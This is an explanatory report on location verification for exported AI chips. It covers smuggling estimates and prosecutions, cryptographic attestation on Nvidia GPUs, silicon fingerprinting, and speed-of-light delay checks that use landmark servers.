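# Location verification for AI chips as a source of real-time information for governments

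## Chips, training runs and what governments can see today

Location verification checks where an AI chip is after its maker has sold it, using evidence that does not depend on the owner's word. Researchers and lawmakers in the United States proposed it to detect chips smuggled past American export controls, mainly into China. Governments might also use the location data to learn something about where developers are training the most powerful AI systems, perhaps soon enough to act on it.

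### The chips and the training run

An AI chip (also called an accelerator, or GPU, for graphics processing unit) is a processor built for the arithmetic AI uses, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips discussed most below, which are the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation, including the B200. Data centres hold the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and mount the servers in racks. A cluster is a group of chips, sometimes many thousands, connected by fast cables and switches so that they can work on one job.

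Training is the largest of these jobs. An AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the chips run text or other data through the model, measure the error in its output, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error, and repeat. The chips split the work and must pool their results at every step, so developers usually put the chips for a large run at one site or a few closely linked ones. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more.

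The amount of computation in a run is a simple product:

computation = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × time

If 50,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes 45 days. Anyone who knows how many chips of each type a developer has, and for how long, can therefore calculate an upper limit on the computation the developer could have used for training.

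Chips are the part of a training run that a government can hope to follow, because the other ingredients are much harder to count from outside. Code and data can be copied at almost no cost, and the finished model is a file that fits on a few disks. Chips come from a handful of firms, carry serial numbers and are expensive. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a buyer in China that paid $120 million for servers with 2,400 H100s. Chips also need a lot of electricity. At 700 watts each, 50,000 H100s draw 35 megawatts before cooling, about the average demand of 30,000 American homes.

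The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and issues the licences. The restrictions have changed several times. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026 and Nvidia later halted the shipments, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

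### From the designer to the data centre

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which a chip can reach its final owner. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them. Others go to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which mounts them in a finished machine. The builder may sell that machine to a data centre operator or pass it to a distributor. The few big distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, rarely deal with the final customer. They pass the machine to a reseller, one of many small firms around the world. The reseller then sells it to a customer, such as a cloud company in Malaysia, which installs it in a rack.

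BIS gets its best information about chips when they leave the United States. Exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS can read the filings. If an export needed a licence, BIS also has the application, which gives the quantity and names the end user. BIS can use these records to count exports, but not to determine what is in a given building now, and the general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. The exception is a class of foreign data centres with advance approval, the Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep such logs but report only twice a year, so BIS's routine count can be six months old.

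Sellers also lose track of chips after a sale, and the law gives them limited reason to look further. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. Warning signs in a deal create a duty to ask questions, and BIS guidance forbids companies to stay deliberately ignorant. The foreign reseller is also liable under American law, but investigators may need help from the reseller's government to trace a chip through its books. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require notice of every re-export and change of ownership. In September 2026 Avellar and Grunewald were still recommending that BIS set up a central registry of chips and their owners.

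Smugglers exploit this gap. Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that a shell company or distributor typically imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies distributors and freight companies as the weak points, and proposes that the government certify distributors and approve freight companies in advance.

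The public account of where AI chips went can come about a year after they were shipped. On 30 November 2026, Gigabyte said that Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were machines it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily article *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

BIS's limited budget is part of the problem. CNAS put it at $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. CNAS also estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press.

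### How many chips leave the legal path

The most widely quoted estimate, from CNAS, is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. This is the median of a simulation, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers modelled two routes, small purchases through shell companies and large ones through cloud companies set up as fronts. They gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, a range of plausible values based on press reports, then sampled from those ranges many times. CNAS warned that the result is not a count of confirmed cases. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited the 140,000 figure without its range when it endorsed the location-verification bill now before Congress.

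Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reached a larger total for a longer period in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The cases it found in indictments and press investigations came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but most smuggling probably goes unseen. Epoch combined an estimate based on the diversion cases with one based on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they handle. This gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

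Much of the width of that range comes from a guess about what share of diversion is detected. Epoch assumed between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25, using tax evasion and corporate fraud as a guide because better figures exist for them. For 2024 alone, its median is 169,000 chips, close to CNAS's figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch modelled the resale half of its estimate on CNAS's work and used some of the same reporting.

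Nvidia long denied that its AI chips were being diverted. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025, as quoted by Transformer. That November he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China. Senators questioned him about that statement a year later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. By then his position had changed. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee on 3 December 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported in *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). The dispute is now about how much smuggling there is and who is responsible for it.

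These totals don't show how many of the chips are in one place, which matters because chips scattered across many sites would not support the same training run as a single cluster of the same total size. Epoch compares its figure of 660,000 with the entire stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025. But some Chinese buyers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and Grunewald spoke of shipments ranging from a handful of chips to 10,000.

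### Super Micro and Megaspeed

The largest smuggling prosecution so far concerns servers built by Super Micro. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and shipped through Taiwan to the buyer, which had a freight firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025.

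Prosecutors say the defendants then set out to deceive auditors and inspectors. They filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of the real product, and used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies. The manufacturer's auditors visited in August 2025. Some of the same dummies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection that December, months after the real servers had gone.

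The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. The prosecutors' account remains an allegation against both him and Liaw. Super Micro is not a defendant.

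The episode is a good argument for testing the chips themselves. Replicas can fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, but they have no working chip to respond to an electronic challenge. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors use serial numbers only as a first screen and confirm a sample by having powered-on chips prove their identity cryptographically.

Epoch cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia inspected the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The shortfall is a reason to investigate, but it does not show where the chips are, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company but was still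 investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some attempts to inspect shipments were refused.

The official response took well over a year, and more than two by a generous count. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that an American inquiry opened in 2024, Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list that June, and in November 2026 BIS added it to the Entity List, which bars it from buying controlled goods without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any diversion had occurred.

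Both cases pushed Congress towards tighter chip controls. A week after the Super Micro indictment, a House committee advanced the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location verification for exported chips, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive then added to the pressure for chip controls in the annual defence bill.

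### Months or hours

Location reports have two distinct uses. One is to detect smuggled chips over months. The other is to inform a government within hours when it has reason to think a frontier training run somewhere is dangerous and wants to find or stop it.

To detect smuggling, an official compares a chip's position with the place on its licence. The comparison can wait a week, and it is useful even if some smugglers evade it. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. The comparison may not help in an emergency, because the training run may use chips that are exactly where their owner said they would be. Those chips may well be in the United States, where there may be no export licence to check. Officials would need to know which sites have enough connected chips, whether those chips are training a model at that moment, on whose behalf,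 and who can turn them off. They would also need more complete coverage than they do for smuggling, where catching nine in ten would be a success, because the one large cluster in ten that a system misses may be the only one that matters.

A chip's correct location also doesn't show who is using it. Epoch noted in April 2026 that customers in China could generally rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries without breaking the export rules. A location check on such a chip would have found no violation. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce did not issue a rule to narrow this gap until 16 November.

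The systems now available were designed to detect smuggling. CNAS recommended that chip owners abroad be required to prove "periodically" that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing them. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require cloud providers outside the United States to run its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to keep chips from being diverted. Avellar and Grunewald consider monitoring future international agreements on AI as well as export enforcement, and they describe the location signal as near-real-time. In their scheme, though, BIS would request checks at intervals, and an odd result would lead to a video call or a visit.

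## How a chip proves which chip it is

An official who checks a chip's location remotely cannot see the device that responds. If a smuggler could leave a cheap stand-in in Malaysia to respond for a chip now running in China, even a precise measurement of where the response came from would not reveal the chip's location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, therefore pairs the distance measurement with a cryptographic proof of identity, called attestation. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement identifying itself and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware.

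### The exchange, step by step

Attestation depends on a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. The private key makes signatures and the public key checks them. The maker can safely publish the public key because nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from it.

The maker gives each chip its own private key at the factory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key "fused onto the GPU", meaning it is permanently written into the silicon. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. A large manufacturer issues these certificates through a chain of authorities. In Nvidia's documentation for its network switches, a root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies the facility at each factory.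 Each facility then certifies individual devices. Anyone who trusts the root authority can follow the chain down to a single device.

Years later, someone wants to check the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how this would work for location. A server opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge. In practice the challenge is a fresh random number. The chip combines this number with its measurements, which are short digests of its firmware and settings, and signs the result:

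signature = Sign(private key, challenge + measurements)

The server then runs the matching check:

Verify(public key, challenge + measurements, signature) = valid or invalid

The random number prevents the owner from recording one good answer and sending it again, because yesterday's signature doesn't fit today's challenge.

A valid signature shows only that the answering device has the private key that goes with the certificate. The verifier (whoever runs the check) must also follow the certificate chain up to the root, check whether the maker has revoked the certificate, and compare the measurements with the reference values the maker publishes for each firmware version. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of such checks as separate true-or-false entries, with a warning if Nvidia has put the certificate on hold.

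Organizations other than Nvidia can act as the verifier. Intel runs a service that can attest Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips (Intel, 2026), and a government could set up its own. The government would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values, so Nvidia remains part of every check.

A chip can fail attestation for innocent reasons. In an advisory about Hopper GPUs, Nvidia explained that a routine repair, which permanently turns off faulty memory channels, changes the chip's measurements. Older drivers do not recognise the change, so attestation fails. The chip's signature may still be valid, since only the measurements have changed. A location scheme would therefore need to distinguish the wrong chip from the right chip in an unexpected configuration. At a site with tens of thousands of chips, even a rare fault of this kind would regularly cause false alarms.

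### Signed firmware and old versions

An owner who could load their own firmware might make the chip sign false measurements. To prevent this, the chip needs a root of trust, a component that has to be assumed reliable because nothing beneath it can check it. Nvidia builds one into the GPU. In a process called secure boot, the chip checks its firmware when it starts and runs it only if Nvidia has signed it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the hardware then blocks changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

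Secure boot alone will accept old firmware, because its signature is also genuine. If Nvidia fixes a flaw that lets an owner falsify reports, an owner who can reinstall the previous version gets the flaw back. Rollback protection makes the chip reject older versions, typically by checking a stored version number that can only go up. Nertney and Mandakolathur include rollback among the attacks that Nvidia's design is meant to resist. For example, according to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers using the security features on Hopper systems cannot expect to return to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have installed 1.8.0.

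None of this forces an owner to install new firmware. A verifier can see from the measurements that a chip is running an outdated version, but somebody then has to decide whether to accept the chip's answers.

### Which chips can do it

The security features of Nvidia's chips differ by generation and, within Ampere, the oldest of the three generations discussed here, by product. According to Nvidia's product brief for the A100 80GB card (Nvidia 2022), the GPU itself provides secure boot and rollback protection, but firmware attestation and key revocation require an additional security chip on the board. Nvidia sold the card both with and without this chip. In a separate notice, Nvidia explained that it offered some data-centre products without the chip because of a severe shortage. It expected the remaining protection to be sufficient for most customers. That was a reasonable view of what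 customers needed, but it left cards in circulation that lack a feature governments might now want.

Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, have attestation built into the GPU. The procedure for a single Blackwell GPU is identical, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. When several GPUs work together in Nvidia's secure mode, Blackwell, unlike Hopper, encrypts the traffic on the fast links between them.

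| Generation | Signed firmware and rollback protection | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100 80GB card) | Yes | Only on boards with an extra security chip |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Built into the GPU |
| Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Built into the GPU, same procedure as Hopper for one GPU |

An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the company's location feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation, and that Nvidia was examining options for the older Hopper and Ampere chips (The Star, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, 2025). Starting with Blackwell would initially leave out nearly all the chips that CNAS estimates were smuggled in 2024, which must have been older models because Blackwell chips reached customers in quantity only at the very end of that year. IAPS judged that makers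 could add location checks purely in software for less than $1 million, including setup and several years of operation, but the owner of a diverted chip would still have to be willing to install the software.

Other companies use similar security hardware. AMD's accelerators contain a security processor that checks the company's signature on firmware. Google puts its Titan security chip in its servers, and Amazon uses its Nitro hardware in its cloud in the same way. Google and Amazon designed these systems largely to protect their own data centres. An outsider trying to identify one of their AI chips would therefore depend on keys and records held by the company under inspection. This would be weaker evidence than checking a customer's chip against Nvidia's records. O'Gara and colleagues warn against tailoring verification too closely to today's most common chips, because a growing number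 of technology companies are designing their own.

### From a key to an owner and a site

The certificate identifies a chip but not its buyer, whom the factory may not know. To use a chip's answer, an official needs a registry that links the chip's identity to an owner and an approved site. IAPS suggests recording a unique identifier for each chip, the company that bought it, and the site or country where it is deployed. IAPS compares this to mobile phones, which each have a unique number that lets a network refuse to connect phones listed as stolen.

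The registry should list each chip's cryptographic identifier, or at least an identifier tied to it. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants moved serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, and those stickers would have matched a registry of printed serial numbers.

A registry also lets officials check whether a chip is at the data centre on its licence, rather than only whether it is outside China. Being at a specific site is much harder to fake. IAPS argues that a smuggler would then need to buy chips registered close to where they would really be used.

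The registry would need constant updating. Owners resell chips and move them between sites, and O'Gara and colleagues note that AI chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators regularly replace them. After an unreported replacement, the registry would list a chip that is no longer there and omit the new one. The Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep such records. A registry built from export licences would also omit chips that never left the United States.

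Suppose a chip registered to a cloud company in Malaysia gives a valid answer. The official learns that a device with that chip's key was switched on, could be reached, and answered after the server sent its challenge. The signature does not show where the device is, because the owner could have forwarded the challenge abroad and sent back the reply. Timing the reply is meant to rule this out. The signature also does not show who is renting the chip, whether it is training a model or sitting idle, or how many other chips it is connected to. The measurements cover only part of the GPU's state, because recording all of it would be impractical.

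If every chip registered at a site gives a valid answer, the official can count the chips by type and calculate the most computation they could perform in a month. The building's total could be higher, because it may also contain unregistered chips.

### When the key leaves the chip

The scheme assumes that the private key stays in the chip where the factory put it. O'Gara and colleagues explain that if an owner can read the key and load it onto another chip that can run the same protocol, the copy can answer every challenge from the approved site while the original works somewhere else. The signatures would be valid, and the response times would be right for the approved site. Officials could catch the fraud if both devices answered, but the smuggler would keep the original offline.

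Nvidia designed its attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data on rented machines from the company that runs them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the design should withstand software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connections around the chip, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. A cloud company has little reason to take its own GPUs apart in a laboratory to spy on a customer. Nvidia did not design the feature to resist a smuggler with a warehouse of diverted chips, who has more reason to take them apart and can do so with unlimited time and nobody watching.

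Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, say that an adversary with physical access could "potentially" extract the keys, and cite published laboratory attacks on other kinds of chip. They do not report that anyone has taken a key from an AI chip. Extraction therefore seems possible for a skilled and well-equipped team, but the evidence does not show that the attack works on an H100 or how much it would cost. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the necessary equipment is becoming cheaper and more accessible, but the chips are also becoming more complex, which makes the right spot to attack harder to find.

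The effort needed to extract each chip's key may matter more than whether extraction is possible at all. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler who has copied one must repeat the work for the next. An attack that takes a specialist a week per chip would be a poor way to disguise a cluster of 10,000 chips, and one that ruins the chip would leave the smuggler unable to use it. The effort per chip would fall sharply if the method could be automated, or if someone stole a signing key higher up the certificate chain. A thief with that signing key could also issue certificates for devices that never existed.

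IAPS expects even imperfect checks to deter companies that want to avoid being caught, but is less confident about a state that doesn't mind being discovered. The risk of copied keys also depends on who owns the chips. In an emergency, a developer that bought its chips legally and keeps them at the registered site may not have copied any keys. The risk is greater with a cluster whose owners meant to hide it from the start, since they would have had months to prepare.

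One response is better physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that erase the key when sensors detect an intrusion, and materials that show inspectors if someone has opened the package. Engineers have used such methods on smaller, cooler devices but have not tested them extensively on chips that draw hundreds of watts and must shed the heat. A false alarm could also shut down a working chip during a training run. Changes to the chip design could take several years to reach production and would not protect chips already sold.

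### Identifying a chip by its physical quirks

Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip without a key. No two chips are exactly alike, and small differences in the silicon affect how quickly each part of a GPU responds. If a program can measure those differences consistently, the results can serve as a fingerprint, with no stored secret to copy.

Their program runs a race between the GPU's many processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors, which work in parallel. One thread in each block tries to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a thread reads is its place in the order of arrival, which differs between GPUs. The program repeats the race over many rounds, and the complete list of numbers is the fingerprint.

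If the race were the same every time, an owner could save the result and send it again after moving the chip. So the program takes a seed, a number that determines which threads compete and how long each one waits before starting. Before selling a chip, the maker would run the program on it with many seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. To check the chip later, a server would send one of those seeds that it had not used before and compare the new fingerprint with the stored one.

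Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks. They compared fingerprints by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, and assigned each check to the GPU with the closest stored record. Using a single run, they identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent (interval 98.5 to 100). In a further test on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

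These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was easier than the real task. The program had to choose the closest of 24 known GPUs, and one of the 24 was always correct. A government would have to decide whether a device presented as chip number 7,512 is that chip or a fake that isn't on the list. This requires setting a cut-off for how much two fingerprints may differ and still count as a match, then measuring how often the system rejects the genuine chip and how often it accepts a fake. Taking the better of two runs helps a genuine chip pass, but it also gives a fake a second chance to pass.

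Even with paired runs, the test does not rule out an error rate of 1.5 percent, which would mean 750 wrong results in each round of checks at a site with 50,000 chips. Tee and Happel expect that telling more GPUs apart would require more fingerprints per chip, both at registration and at each check.

They also don't show whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use. Some of the difference between fingerprints could come from the machine around the chip, which would make the method useless for recognising a chip that has moved. Ruling this out would require a larger study that moves the same GPUs between servers and tests them again.

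The fingerprint's running time is another difficulty. The fingerprint has to be part of the timed answer, since otherwise a decoy could pass the seed to the real chip in another country and wait for the result. But the program takes 2.9 seconds to run. If that time varied by one percent, or if an owner overclocked the chip to run the program one percent faster, the 29-millisecond difference would be enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres over optical fibre. A large test would have to show that the running time is almost constant and that nobody can shorten it.

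It would also have to show that an attacker cannot imitate the chip in software. Tee and Happel say establishing this would probably take several rounds of experts trying to break the system and designers improving it, preferably with inside knowledge of how the GPUs work. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that breaking one would not be enough.

Frequent checks would require more work before each chip is sold, because the server can use each seed only once. At eight runs per seed, as in the test, storing enough fingerprints for one check a day over five years would occupy each chip for almost 12 hours. For hourly checks, it would take almost 12 days.

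## How signal delay limits where a chip can be

In delay-based verification, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends a challenge to a chip and times its signed answer. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the server can use the delay to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. Forwarding the challenge to a chip abroad does not avoid this limit, since the challenge and answer still have to travel there and back.

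### The formula

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, and the chip has to produce its answer in between. The shortest possible round trip over fibre is therefore:

round-trip time = (2 × distance ÷ 200) + processing time

Real round trips take longer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Rearranging the formula gives the greatest distance that fits a measured time:

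maximum distance = 100 × (round-trip time − minimum processing time)

The distance is in kilometres and the times are in milliseconds.

If a chip licensed for Malaysia answers a landmark in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of Singapore, ignoring processing time. That area includes Kuala Lumpur and the south of the Malay Peninsula, but also Singapore and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. Southern China is about 2,000 km away at its nearest, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The official can therefore rule out China, but cannot tell from this one measurement that the chip is in Malaysia.

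In its 2024 report, IAPS did a similar calculation using real delays to a server in Osaka. The average one-way time from a data centre in Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the maximum distance at 933 km. From Shanghai, it was 24.24 milliseconds, or 4,848 km. The Tokyo result narrowly rules out China, since the nearest Chinese territory, by the border with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km from Osaka. One more millisecond on the round trip would have made the result inconclusive. An official would see the Shanghai time if someone had smuggled the chip there, but this would not prove smuggling, because a chip in Tokyo with a very slow connection could produce the same time.

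The round-trip time gives only a maximum distance, so the chip could be anywhere within a circle of that radius. Adding delay can make a chip look farther away but never nearer. If an owner in China delays the reply, the circle grows but still includes China. Once the round trip exceeds about 200 milliseconds, the circle covers the whole planet, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that regulators could treat such a wide result as a sign of tampering.

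One fast answer is enough to show that a chip is not in China. A slow answer could mean smuggling, a bad connection or an owner who does not want to be located, so an official needs other evidence to tell which.

### The time inside the chip

The minimum processing time in the formula has to be the shortest time in which anyone could make the chip answer, not a typical time. If officials subtract 10 milliseconds because most chips need that long, and a smuggler finds a way to do the work in 5, the chip could be 500 km farther away than officials think. They could avoid this risk by subtracting nothing, but then every millisecond an honest owner's chip spends on its answer would add 100 km to its possible distance.

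In the Malaysian example, the check could work without subtracting signing time from the measured delay, if signing is quick. The signal takes 4 milliseconds and an answer from China would take at least 20, so the chip could take almost 16 milliseconds to sign and still prove that it is outside China. Some processors are fast enough. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a system for checking machine-learning jobs spread over several computers, obtained a signed report from the security processor in an AMD server CPU (the general-purpose processor that runs a server) in less than 7 milliseconds. At that speed, the whole exchange with Singapore would take less than 11 milliseconds, which would show that the chip is within 1,100 km of Singapore.

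Attestation on a server with an Nvidia GPU takes much longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed the full procedure 100 times on a machine with an H200 and an Intel CPU. It took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds, even though all the software ran on one computer and there was no network delay. This procedure can't be used as the timed answer because, at 100 km per millisecond, an ordinary variation of 31 milliseconds would change the distance estimate by 3,100 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to southern China.

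Much of the 1.16 seconds may come from steps other than the GPU's signature, though. The procedure also collects measurements from both processors and checks them against reference values, which a landmark can do after stopping its clock. The formula requires only the shortest time the GPU can take to sign a challenge. Nvidia could measure this on its own chips but does not appear to have published a figure.

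A later design outline from IAPS shows why it is risky to avoid the problem by timing a simple network ping, which takes almost no processing, and asking for the signature separately. Most GPUs cannot run the location protocol themselves, so the server's CPU exchanges messages with the landmark on the GPU's behalf. If the GPU signs once at the start and the CPU then answers the timed pings, the landmark has measured the distance to the CPU, and the GPU could be in another country. IAPS says the CPU should relay only messages that the GPU has signed, and notes that newer products that place the two processors side by side limit how far apart they can be.

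Designers therefore have to make the GPU take part in the timed step without slowing that step much. The GPU and the landmark could, for example, agree on a temporary secret key beforehand and keep it from the CPU. The GPU could then use the key for a calculation much quicker than a normal signature. Nvidia would need to confirm whether today's GPUs could do this after a firmware update.

### Adding more landmarks

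Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If a second landmark, in Kuala Lumpur, gets an answer from the Malaysian chip in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of that city, which rules out Singapore and Indonesia.

The number of landmarks needed depends on what officials want to know. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a few dozen would be enough to check only that chips are outside restricted countries. North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe are far enough from China and Russia to need only several each. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each major city or subregion might need its own. Good accuracy worldwide is a more demanding goal, for which AI Frontiers puts the number at fewer than 500.

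A chip's location is hardest to verify near a border. Seoul is about 40 km from North Korea, so a landmark there would need to receive a chip's answer within 0.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is across the border. Half a millisecond of unexplained processing would make that impossible. Chips in Malaysia, which has been central to the smuggling cases so far, are much easier to check because the country is far from China.

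IAPS describes how a landmark network might work. The operator rents servers to act as landmarks, choosing cloud data centres with direct links to the internet providers that chip owners use. Owners open their firewalls to the landmarks, since normal security settings would block the messages. The chip connects to one landmark and proves its identity, and that landmark sends the chip's network address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location. Each of these typically sends 20 pings and keeps the fastest result. Congestion can only slow a message down, so the fastest result is the closest to the physical limit.

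The landmarks also ping one another. The distances between them are known, so these pings show how distance relates to delay on real connections, which are slower than light in a straight fibre. IAPS proposes a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay and is high enough to cover about 95 percent of the measurements between landmarks. This calibration makes the circles smaller and more useful, but they can exclude a chip's true location, which the physical formula never does for a chip that answers over fibre. The curve is wrong for about one connection in 20, and an owner with an unusually fast connection could make a chip look nearer to a landmark than it is.

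An official might use calibrated estimates to decide which chips deserve attention, then rely on the physical limit when accusing or clearing a company. IAPS recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the results are consistently suspicious, so building a fair case against a chip takes much longer than clearing one, which takes milliseconds.

Even a dense network would not show whether thousands of chips are in the same building. The 2024 IAPS report notes that detecting large clusters would be impractical if chip locations are uncertain by more than several kilometres. An uncertainty of 5 km corresponds to 0.05 milliseconds on the round trip, far less than the likely variation in signing time. Officials would have to rely mainly on the registry or an inspection to connect chips to a particular building.

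### Indirect routes

Internet traffic often takes a roundabout path because providers send it where they have agreements and spare capacity. IAPS describes how a message from Moscow to a server in New York, about 7,500 km away, might travel 11,050 km, passing through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic. According to the same report, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times farther away. That delay would not have helped a landmark in Seoul narrow down the location of a chip in Shanghai, because a signal can reach anywhere on Earth and return in 356 milliseconds.

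A detour enlarges a chip's circle, so it can make a legitimate chip fail the test but cannot help a smuggled chip pass. In parts of the world with less developed networks, internet providers may send domestic traffic through another country. Officials could assume the worst about any chip they cannot clear, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, but they would then treat companies with poor connections as suspects.

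The problem gets worse if officials want a limit that holds for every kind of signal. Radio and laser links through air or space can carry messages at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so the limit must use 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. This raises the ceiling for the Tokyo chip in the Osaka example from 933 to about 1,400 km, far enough to include Shanghai. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS estimated that chips in their reported locations might fail a test using this stricter speed more than half the time. The Malaysian chip would still pass easily, because its ceiling would rise only from 400 to 600 km.

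Closer landmarks with direct connections reduce these failures. Officials could also record each site's normal response time when the chips are installed and ask questions if it suddenly changes, although the cause could be an internet provider switching to a different cable.

### What researchers have tested

There is little evidence of how well delay-based verification works on AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald say that a "rudimentary" version has worked on Nvidia's H100, but they give no results. There are no public figures for how precisely the prototype located chips, how often it failed or how long the H100 took to sign. Their account suggests that the basic exchange works, but not that it works reliably for tens of thousands of chips.

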